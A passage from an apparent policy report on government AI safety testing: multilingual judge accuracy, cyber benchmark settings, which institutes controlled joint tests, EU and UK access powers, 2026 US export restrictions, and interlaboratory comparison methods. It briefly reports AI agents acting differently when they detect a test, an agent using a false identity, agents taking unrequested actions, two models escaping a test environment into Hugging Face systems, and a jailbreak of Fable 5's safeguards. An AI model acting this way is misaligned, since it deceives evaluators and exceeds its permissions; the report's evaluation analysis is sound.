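Models C and D judged the agents' complete records, as did human annotators. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Model C disagreed with the annotators about 23% of the time on average, and Model D about 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most types of task. On fraud tasks, for example, the two models' disagreement rates were 10% and 14% in French but 30% and 38% in Kiswahili. Model D's developer says the model supports only English, which may be part of the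 reason.

The judges were usually more lenient than people. Some passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which human annotators counted as partial compliance. But a judge could also be stricter than people, depending on the type of task. Japan's team compared one judge's marks with human marks for one of the agents in English. When the user was malicious, the judge passed the agent 66% of the time and people passed it 49% of the time. In tests with planted instructions, the judge passed it 26% of the time and people 66%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an overall score, so a judge can look fairly accurate on average and still be very inaccurate for one kind of risk.

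A judge's weakness in a language can also vary from one exercise to the next. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement in February 2025, and Japanese, which had the most disagreement then, was not among the worst three in July. The tasks and judges had changed between the two exercises. A government therefore needs to compare the judge with its own annotators on each new test rather than rely on an earlier check.

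#### How settings affected the hacking tests

Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia jointly ran the cyber strand, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also notes. They tested two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on the 79 easier tasks of the Intercode benchmark. Each institute started from the same baseline and then varied some settings. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts.

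In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks and Model F about 57%, but neither solved much more than 10% of the Cybench tasks. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. Changing the prompts or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect overall, partly because the agents found workarounds. For example, without the tool for running Python code, they ran Python from the command line.

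On about half of the Intercode tasks, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. In transcripts of its failed Cybench attempts, Model E repeated the same ideas, so the token limit probably doesn't explain the failures, even though the model reached it in 81% of them. Model F tended to give up early. A stronger model might well make use of a higher limit.

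The reports conflict over the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate and left Model F's unchanged. Their list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI repeats that version. The detailed analysis is more convincing because it explains the difference. The testers had limited the randomness of Model F's output in other ways, but had not done so for Model E. Either way, a temperature that suits one model can reduce another's success rate, so it is worth later testers trying several on a few tasks first.

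Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed every time, at least in part because the test computer couldn't reach a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Most of the affected tasks were still solvable another way, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

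### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues used the published reports and a four-part framework to work out how much control each member had. *Power* is the authority over design and infrastructure described in the previous section. *Access* covers the terms on which an evaluator can use models and computers, including whether it runs the model itself, how long the arrangement lasts and who can end it. *Adequacy* depends on whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place where its findings are meant to be used. *Independence* is the ability to choose what to test, publish the findings, repeat the work and continue as new models come out, all without anyone else's approval. They record credit, such as co-authorship, separately because a government can receive credit for a test it could not repeat.

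The two kinds of power combine into four positions. An evaluator with little control over either design or infrastructure is in an "extractive collaboration", supplying data or labour for other people's work. One that controls the design but depends on someone else's infrastructure is in "dependent innovation". One that controls both, and is limited mainly by money or staff, has "constrained independence". One that runs tests others have designed is in "execution without design", as the EU AI Office was in July 2025.

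Constrained independence need not be expensive. A South African university team reached it with its own computers and some paid cloud services, and a Ugandan organisation used a grant covering about 20 hours of high-end computing. But both studied much narrower questions than a full safety evaluation of a frontier model. The framework treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, while free cloud credits count only as partial control. This is lenient towards grants, since they can leave the evaluator with nothing when the project ends, just as credits can.

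Adan and colleagues compiled 29 records of the joint tests, one for each member in each exercise it joined. The table summarises them. "Led" includes leading one strand of an exercise. "Design" means the institute contributed something new, such as tasks, metrics or its own variations, and "support" means translation, marking, analysis or comments.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
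|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Support | Absent |
| Japan | Role unknown | Led, ran models | Support |
| Australia | Role unknown | Design, ran models | Design, ran models |
| France | Role unknown | Design | Design, ran models |
| South Korea | Role unknown | Support | Design, ran models |
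| EU AI Office | Role unknown | Support | Support, ran models |
| Canada | Role unknown | Support | Support |
| Kenya | Role unknown | Support | Design |

Every institute that led an exercise, or a strand of one, also ran models in it, though some ran more of the tests than others. In February 2025, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while its co-leader Japan only repeated those in Japanese. In the July cyber strand, Britain shared the main runs with two other members. But leaders usually controlled the runs, the marking instructions and the analysis.

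Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any exercise, though Kenya's role did grow. In February 2025 it marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In July it also wrote the ten fraud tasks, which included phishing and impersonation, and worked on the cyber transcripts. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the July exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya's didn't run models. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and wrote the rules for scoring them, and there is no record that Kenya has a right to run them again. Adan and colleagues therefore still class its role as extractive. The word seems harsh for a government that put its own concerns into an international test and received credit for it, though Kenya did have less control than the institutes that ran models.

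Canada's role makes the pattern harder to explain by national wealth. It translated and marked two languages in the second exercise and one in the third, and it contributed to the cyber analysis, much as Kenya did. Canada may have preferred to do this work and let others run the models. That would be sensible in a joint project, since running the models centrally prevents accidental differences like those in the pilot, but it disadvantages a member that doubts a result and has no means of checking it.

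Adan and colleagues also argue that the judges performed worst in the languages of participants with the least control, who were best placed to notice the errors. The Kiswahili results in the July exercise fit this claim. The Hindi results fit it less well, because Singapore, which led the strand, supplied the Hindi analysis. In the earlier exercise, the worst results were in Japanese, the language of a co-leader. No Indian institute supported the work in Telugu or Hindi. Adan and colleagues accept that their records can't show that the distribution of control caused the failures.

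This evidence comes entirely from documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records contain no information about what the institute did. If the table doesn't show that an institute ran models, it may still have run them without any report mentioning it. The documents also can't show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. Three researchers coded the cases and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they didn't publish a measure of how often they disagreed. They plan to interview participants, which could answer the question about Kenya and Canada.

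They propose conditions for future exercises that would be easy to check. Each participant would lead part of the test and get its own access to the model and computing power, on written terms lasting several years. Organisers would check automated judges in every language, and participants could publish separately and keep using the data and tools they had helped to build. Kenya's published record in July 2025 does not fully meet any of these conditions. Direct access for everyone would cost more and be much harder to arrange for an unreleased model than for the downloadable models used in most of these tests.

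### The missing American institute

The United States was the only member that did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and neither report on it gives a reason. The American institute had led the pilot with Britain and Singapore, but its only recorded role in the second exercise was to comment on the cyber analysis. The testers in July still used the institute's published software for running Cybench.

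The United States stayed in the Network and hosted its December 2025 meeting in San Diego. NIST later said that the points agreed there reflected many of the American centre's own efforts, and that the centre's work in the Network was meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The guidance that the Network published in July 2026 builds on a NIST draft on automated benchmark tests. The United States has therefore continued to influence the shared methods while doing less of the shared testing. Its participation in future exercises matters to the other members because most frontier developers are American.

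### From joint tests to shared guidance

Members agreed on eight principles in San Diego. Besides those described earlier, such as stating the purpose of a test in advance, they include checking the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short. Evaluators should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They should also choose settings according to whether they want to know the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. The AI Security Institute lists five questions that remained open, including what evaluators should prioritise when they can't do everything and how to test whole systems.

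The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addresses several problems from the joint tests. It treats generating answers and scoring them as separate steps. Evaluators who want to compare models should always score them with the same rubric and judge. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that works badly with one model shows little about what that model can do. By this standard, the American team's extra work on SQuAD2.0 was legitimate, but its score was not directly comparable with the British one.

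The guidance also recommends comparing early results with published scores from the developer or other testers, and investigating any large difference. That might have caught the fault in Singapore's GSM8K run without involving two other laboratories, though it only works for models and benchmarks with published scores. Evaluators should keep full logs of both the tested model and the automated judge, so that another member could examine a disputed result without running the model again.

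Besides checking automated judges against human marks, evaluators should consider using several judges. They should also consider whether to automate the marking at all, because automation may lead them to test what software can easily mark instead of what they want to know.

The guidance also warns that models may cheat, for instance by finding the answers online or in files testers left behind, and that they may behave differently when they detect a test. Seah and colleagues had seen signs of the second problem in July 2025, when an agent filled in an official application with a false identity and described the task as a simulation. Testers can search transcripts for such remarks, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

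The document doesn't cover how members should divide the work in a joint test. The AI Security Institute says members' next guidance will focus particularly on agents, the subject of the latest joint exercise. Adan and colleagues looked for a fourth joint exercise but had found none by October 2026.

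## When a government runs the model itself: agreements, laws and home-state limits

A government that runs a model itself can choose the prompts, read every transcript and repeat a doubtful result. If the model's weights are public, the government needs only enough computing power. A closed model stays on computers the developer controls, so the government needs either the developer's agreement or a law that requires the developer to give access. Britain relies on agreements, and the European Union has a law. In 2026 the United States showed that a developer's home state can block foreign testers even when the developer has been willing to work with them.

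### Britain's voluntary agreements

AISI tests unreleased models only because developers let it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. They credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and its testers have caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for.

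Developers benefit too. In the weeks before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff tried to break the model's safeguards. Together they spent thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic later cited these tests when the US government questioned the model's safety.

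An agreement can cover things that would be hard to write into a law, such as regular conversations with the developer's engineers. But the developer decides which models to share, when and in what form. An institute that depends on the developer's goodwill may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the developer.

### The EU's legal power to test models

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but can't use its powers themselves. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists the four main ones:

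| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, and demand the access it needs to do so |
| 93 | Order a company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving false or incomplete answers. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

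Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can test whether a company is meeting its obligations if the documents it has obtained don't settle the question. It can also investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The main expected trigger for such an investigation is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

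The Commission can ask for source code and for access through a programming interface or other technical means. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. Before the Commission makes a demand, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, which could make the demand unnecessary.

The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It may well need them, because the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

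It is less clear whether the law covers unreleased models. Stan (2026) says in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so a developer could argue that Article 92 doesn't apply until release.

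#### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or show compliance another way. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. They also agree to have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

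The Code therefore makes outside testing routine, while Article 92 is for cases where the AI Office has a particular reason to evaluate a model. But under the Code, the company chooses the evaluators and doesn't have to choose a government institute.

#### Enforcement so far

The AI Office began with Article 91, sending its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

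By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Office had used Article 92 to demand access to a model, though it may have held structured dialogues in private. Some politicians want it to move faster. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

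The EU's best-known access to a frontier model came through negotiation instead. On 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with exceptional hacking ability, after talks between the Commission and the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had promised access to Mythos 5 three months earlier, and the agency still had no access to the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The Commission's new powers may have helped the negotiations, but the EU still got the model late and did not get the latest version.

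### The June 2026 restriction on foreign access

Part of that delay probably began in Washington. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had cancelled a 21 May signing ceremony because of worries about American competitiveness, and had shortened the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. The order created no licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department imposed one on two models ten days later under a different law.

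Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

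As worded, the directive also covered the British officials who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. AISI's work did not give Britain a say in the decision or any evident exemption from it.

#### What the two sides said about the evidence

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The administration accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities.

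Anthropic disagreed, saying in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also said that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. If this is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But this is the company's own account, and outsiders can't compare it with the government's concern because the government's letter didn't give details.

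The legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export. Rasser notes that a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server never receives the software, so it is unsettled whether these rules apply. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. Relations between the company and the administration were already bad, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, but Rasser doesn't claim that the June order was retaliation. He objects that the government had no trusted procedure for checking the evidence and no remedy milder than a shutdown.

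#### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small approved group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all of them American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

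The company also promised the US government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large allocation of computing power for government tests. It made no such promises to any other government in that announcement. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme had to wait while Anthropic "coordinated" with the US government about their access. ENISA got the model more than two months after the formal controls ended. The home state can therefore delay foreign access without a legal order if the company chooses to consult it first.

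OpenAI had a similar experience in the same month, when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### The voluntary framework of August

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by the start of August, the deadline set in the June order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that the government invites companies to take. Talks about the next steps were already under way.

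The order contains little that would help a foreign institute plan. It refers to "trusted partners", who may receive a model after the government has had access to it, but Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that it gives no criteria for choosing them. She is mainly concerned with which American infrastructure companies will qualify, but an allied government can't tell whether it could qualify either, or what it would have to do. By September, officials were describing American review before foreign testing as established policy.

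### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first submitting it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and that comparable American organisations did receive this one. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to add other partners.

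On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior administration official explained that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

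The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters, in a story in The Straits Times, interpreted this as a softer American stance on international AI safety. Two days earlier, the president's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access. The Telegraph said he had lobbied for the change. Narayan gave credit to a recent summit with King Charles that brought ministers and technology executives together.

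Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, from the Politico report to the reversal. But Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before that report, so the disruption lasted at least 40 days. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Public accounts of the reversal don't mention a written guarantee. By mid-November AISI still had access but no legal right to it.

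### Should the home state test first?

American officials have a reasonable argument for going first. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed them, and the US government is responsible for American systems. The June order sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate those fixes. Each extra group of testers also increases the risk that a model or a list of flaws could leak. A short American review does allies little harm if they still have time to run their own tests before launch.

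That last condition is hard to meet. If AISI's two to four weeks of routine tests followed a 30-day American review, the two together could delay a launch by six to eight weeks. A company with competitors may not wait that long, and would be more likely to release the model after the American review, leaving Britain without early warning. Access limits can also hurt defenders, as security leaders argued in opposing the June controls, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

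The security argument for keeping a model from foreign governments is also stronger when the company restricts who can use it. Mythos 5.1 went to a few approved organisations, so keeping it from foreign governments limited who could use it. Companies intend to sell models like Opus 5.5 around the world, so keeping one from an allied institute protects American systems only for the few weeks before launch, and only if the institute is a serious leak risk.

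An American review may not always have come first. AISI and the US government both worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. Anthropic's account doesn't give the exact order, so the Americans may have had the model earlier, but the account fits parallel testing better than AISI waiting for American approval.

The June dispute is another reason to have a second tester. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and each had an interest in the answer. AISI, which had no such interest and already knew the safeguards, could have given a third opinion within days if both sides had wanted one. An outside opinion can't replace the home state's judgement about its own security, but it could show other governments whether that judgement rests on good evidence.

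Parallel testing, in which both governments test the model during the same weeks, would meet most of the concerns on both sides. The British institute could report flaws in American systems to American officials before telling anyone else. The arrangement would need strict rules for handling the model and the findings, and the United States would have to accept that another government might reach a different conclusion before launch.

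### What each government can bargain with

#### Access to a market

The EU has the strongest legal position of any government outside the United States. A company that refuses an evaluation risks a large fine and could lose the right to sell its model to European customers. This threat is credible when the model has many users in the EU.

The threat is much weaker against a model that isn't for sale in the EU. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and the AI Act arguably doesn't apply to a model that its developer hasn't placed on the EU market. The models with the most dangerous abilities may therefore be the hardest for the EU to demand, because developers are most likely to restrict them. Carrying out the threat would also hurt European companies, which would lose tools they depend on, and the EU's own defenders might lose them too. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI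 cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) mentions this dependence in its headline.

American export controls could also conflict with the EU's powers. Suppose the Commission demanded access to a model under Article 92 while an order like the one in June barred the company from giving foreigners access. The company would probably pay a European fine or leave the European market rather than break American law. Either way, the EU wouldn't get its test results. This conflict hasn't happened yet, because the June controls ended a month before the EU's powers began.

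#### Expertise

Britain's main asset is a team that finds problems developers have missed. This expertise makes companies want to cooperate, which a legal demand can't do. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is another advantage because other institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States.

In the September dispute, AISI's skill didn't stop the White House from asking companies to withhold models. It may have helped bring about the reversal, but Narayan's lobbying, the summit and wider relations between the two governments could have mattered as much. Other public bodies and American nonprofits now offer similar testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it could, among other things, set requirements for British testing companies and research how to verify what AI companies do. They think it could be an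 honest broker on such technical questions because it belongs to neither the United States nor China.

#### Intelligence

A government may know which hackers are targeting its banks, or how a weapons programme is trying to use AI. It can use this knowledge to design realistic tests and warn the developer about attempted misuse. The United States has put the NSA at the centre of its classified testing, so a country whose intelligence agencies already work closely with the NSA may learn about a model even if its AI institute can't run it, which could soften the effects of losing access. But what one intelligence agency tells another usually stays secret, so it can't support a public test result or help a regulator justify a decision.

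#### Computing capacity

A government with its own computing power can repeat other institutes' tests on open-weight models. It may also offer a developer land, electricity or data centres in return for cooperation. But hosting a company's computers doesn't by itself give a government the right to examine the models on them. Computing power is also the easiest of these assets for a developer to replace. Anthropic even promised to supply computing power for the US government's tests.

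The United States has all four assets and legal authority over the companies, which is why developers treat even its requests almost as orders. Britain has strong expertise and close intelligence ties, but its market is smaller than the EU's and it has no access law. It could pass one that made early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Such a law would protect AISI if a developer decided to stop cooperating, but not if the US government forbade the developer to cooperate.

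### Governments with none of these assets

Most governments have a small market, few specialist testers, and little useful intelligence or computing power, so a developer loses almost nothing by refusing them pre-release access. The June controls would have shut them out along with everyone else, and the October reversal helped only Britain.

Such a government can still buy access to a closed model after launch and run its own tests in its own languages. It can also rent enough computing power to test some open-weight models. To test an unreleased model, it will have to give its tests to a host that has access, and the September dispute showed that one host is not enough. It would be safer to make agreements with at least two hosts, including one in the developer's home state, where a restriction on foreign access is least likely to interrupt the work. That host may be harder to persuade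 and less independent of the government that imposed the restriction.

Small countries can also pool their markets. Many EU members acting alone could not make a frontier developer give them access to its model, but the Commission can demand access on behalf of all of them. Another regional group could try the same approach, but it would need a common law, a market large enough for developers to care about, and a team that could carry out an evaluation once a developer agreed. The EU has the law and the market but is still building its evaluation team, which has 36 people.

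## Making tests from different countries give comparable results

If a government gives its test to two hosts, in case one of them loses access, the two scores will probably differ, even if both hosts run the same model on the same tasks. The government must then work out whether the gap is due to chance, a mistake or a reasonable difference in method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current ways of measuring AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. Laboratories that measure physical quantities have long dealt with such disagreements, and some of their methods would work for AI.

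### Why two institutes can disagree

Two institutes may not have tested quite the same model, even if it had the same name. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One company may let it read less text at a time, or round its weights to save memory (quantisation). A model can also answer the same question differently each time, even with its temperature set to zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests together.

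Limits on length can have a similar effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of six models, found that several providers count a model's hidden reasoning towards the same limit as its visible answer. This cut some answers short, so the researchers had to raise the limit and redo the analysis. Limits on messages or steps affect agents in the same way. An agent that needs 60 steps to break into a computer will seem unable to do it if the tester allows only 50.

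Small details of the prompt and the scoring software can matter even more. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. One benchmark's prompt contained a placeholder showing where the answer should go. Two of the models returned mostly empty answers, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder. In another case, the software took the first answer letter in a model's explanation as its final choice, which created a 48-point gap between that model and similar ones.

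Institutes can also choose to test differently, by giving an agent different tools or putting more work into elicitation. People who quote a score often overlook these choices. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists cases in which the same model has different published scores on the same benchmark. The developer's score for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, differs from a public leaderboard's by about 22 points.

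#### Differences between automated judges

Two institutes can use the same judge and still get different results if they give it different instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the judge's prompt could move a safety score by 24 points and change the order of models in the middle of the ranking. The wording mattered about as much as the choice of judge. A pass mark of, say, 80% therefore means little unless the test also specifies the judge and its exact instructions. The study had no human marks to compare with, so it can't show which wording was best.

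The choice of judge affects scores more on some tasks than on others. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applied different benchmarks' scoring methods to the same answers. Ratings varied nearly twice as much for prompts from HarmEval as for prompts from StrongREJECT (standard deviations of 0.197 and 0.107). StrongREJECT's prompts were chosen to have specific answers that a judge can check. HarmEval's prompts were selected by software for toxic language, which doesn't ensure that a judge can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. A government writing its own tasks can therefore avoid some later arguments by asking for specific, checkable answers.

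### How national measurement institutes compare results

The mutual recognition arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM MRA) lets countries recognise each other's calibration certificates. Thirty-eight countries and two international organisations signed it in 1999, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). BIPM (2026) told the World Trade Organization that, by June 2026, measurement institutes from more than 100 countries, with about 98% of the world's GDP, were taking part. *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, from Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, explains that members first establish how closely their national standards agree.

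They do this through key comparisons. A committee of specialists chooses a measurement that tests the main techniques in a field. One institute, called the pilot, writes the protocol and arranges for the others to measure the same object or sample, such as a metal weight. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the rules, including these:

- A result doesn't count unless the laboratory reports its uncertainty and shows how it calculated it.
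- If a result looks wrong, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its figures without revealing the size of the anomaly or whether the result is too high or too low.
- A laboratory can't withdraw a bad result unless the cause lies outside its own work, such as damage to the object.
- Participants agree on a confidential draft, the specialists approve it, and the final report names each laboratory beside its result.

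The rule about anomalies would be useful for AI institutes. In the Network's 2024 pilot, Singapore's team could see how far its score was below the others. The teams found a real fault, but a laboratory that knows how far its result is from the others may stop looking once it has found an error of that size.

The comparison produces a reference value, usually calculated from the participants' results. Each laboratory then receives a "degree of equivalence", which is the distance of its result from the reference value and the uncertainty in that distance. If a poor result contradicts the laboratory's stated measurement capabilities, its regional organisation must send a plan for fixing the problem within 90 days. If the problem remains six months after detection, the public database greys out the affected capability. The country loses recognition for that measurement but keeps its place in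 the arrangement.

The protocol lets laboratories use different techniques, because it aims to compare what each can do with its own methods. AI institutes could likewise run the same tasks on the same model and let each team choose its scaffolding, provided they had already checked that their scoring agreed.

Smaller laboratories can also take part. Regional groups run their own comparisons and link them to the global one through laboratories, preferably at least two, that take part in both. A newcomer can join as a "pilot study" participant to see how it performs, without having its name published in the database. An African or South East Asian group of AI institutes could use the same approach, with Kenya or Singapore as one of the links to the Network.

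### Checking whether two results agree

Laboratories often use a score called E_n, or normalised error, to decide whether a result agrees with the reference value. NIST's *PT/ILC Report Terminology Guidance* gives the formula:

E_n = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²)

Here x is the laboratory's result and X is the reference value. U_x and U_X are their expanded uncertainties, margins wide enough to give about 95% confidence. The result agrees with the reference if E_n is between −1 and 1.

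Suppose an institute reports that a model completed 62% of a set of hacking tasks, with an uncertainty of ±4 points, and the reference value is 55% ± 3. Then E_n = (62 − 55) / √(4² + 3²) = 7/5 = 1.4. This is above the limit of 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the institute should look for a cause. The score can't show whether the institute's result or the reference value is wrong.

One weakness of E_n is that a laboratory with unstable results can pass more easily, because its uncertainty is larger. *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data* (Frahm and Wright, 2022) found this problem in past comparisons of flow, temperature and pressure measurements. If the institute above had reported 62% ± 10, its E_n would have fallen to 0.67 and it would have passed with the same seven-point gap. The paper favours criteria that allow a third verdict, "inconclusive", when a comparison is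 too imprecise to show anything. This would suit AI tests, which are often small.

Under NIST's guidance, a laboratory's uncertainty should also be less than a third of the tolerance, the largest error acceptable in practice. If an error of ten points in an AI test could change a government's decision, the uncertainty should be below about 3.3 points. For a model that succeeds half the time, this would take about 865 tasks.

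#### Comparing answers task by task

Few contributed tests will be that large. A 200-task test, like the one on mobile-payment fraud, has a sampling error of about ±7 points at a score of 50%, because a different 200 tasks might have been easier or harder. Putting ±7 into the formula for both institutes gives a combined uncertainty of about ±10 points. Scores of 62% and 55% would then count as agreeing, with an E_n of 0.7.

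But this calculation assumes that the errors in the two results are independent. If both institutes used the same 200 tasks and the tasks happened to be easy, both scores would be too high. That shared error isn't evidence of whether the institutes followed the same procedure, and it mostly disappears when they compare their results task by task.

In this example, one institute recorded 124 successes and the other 110. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

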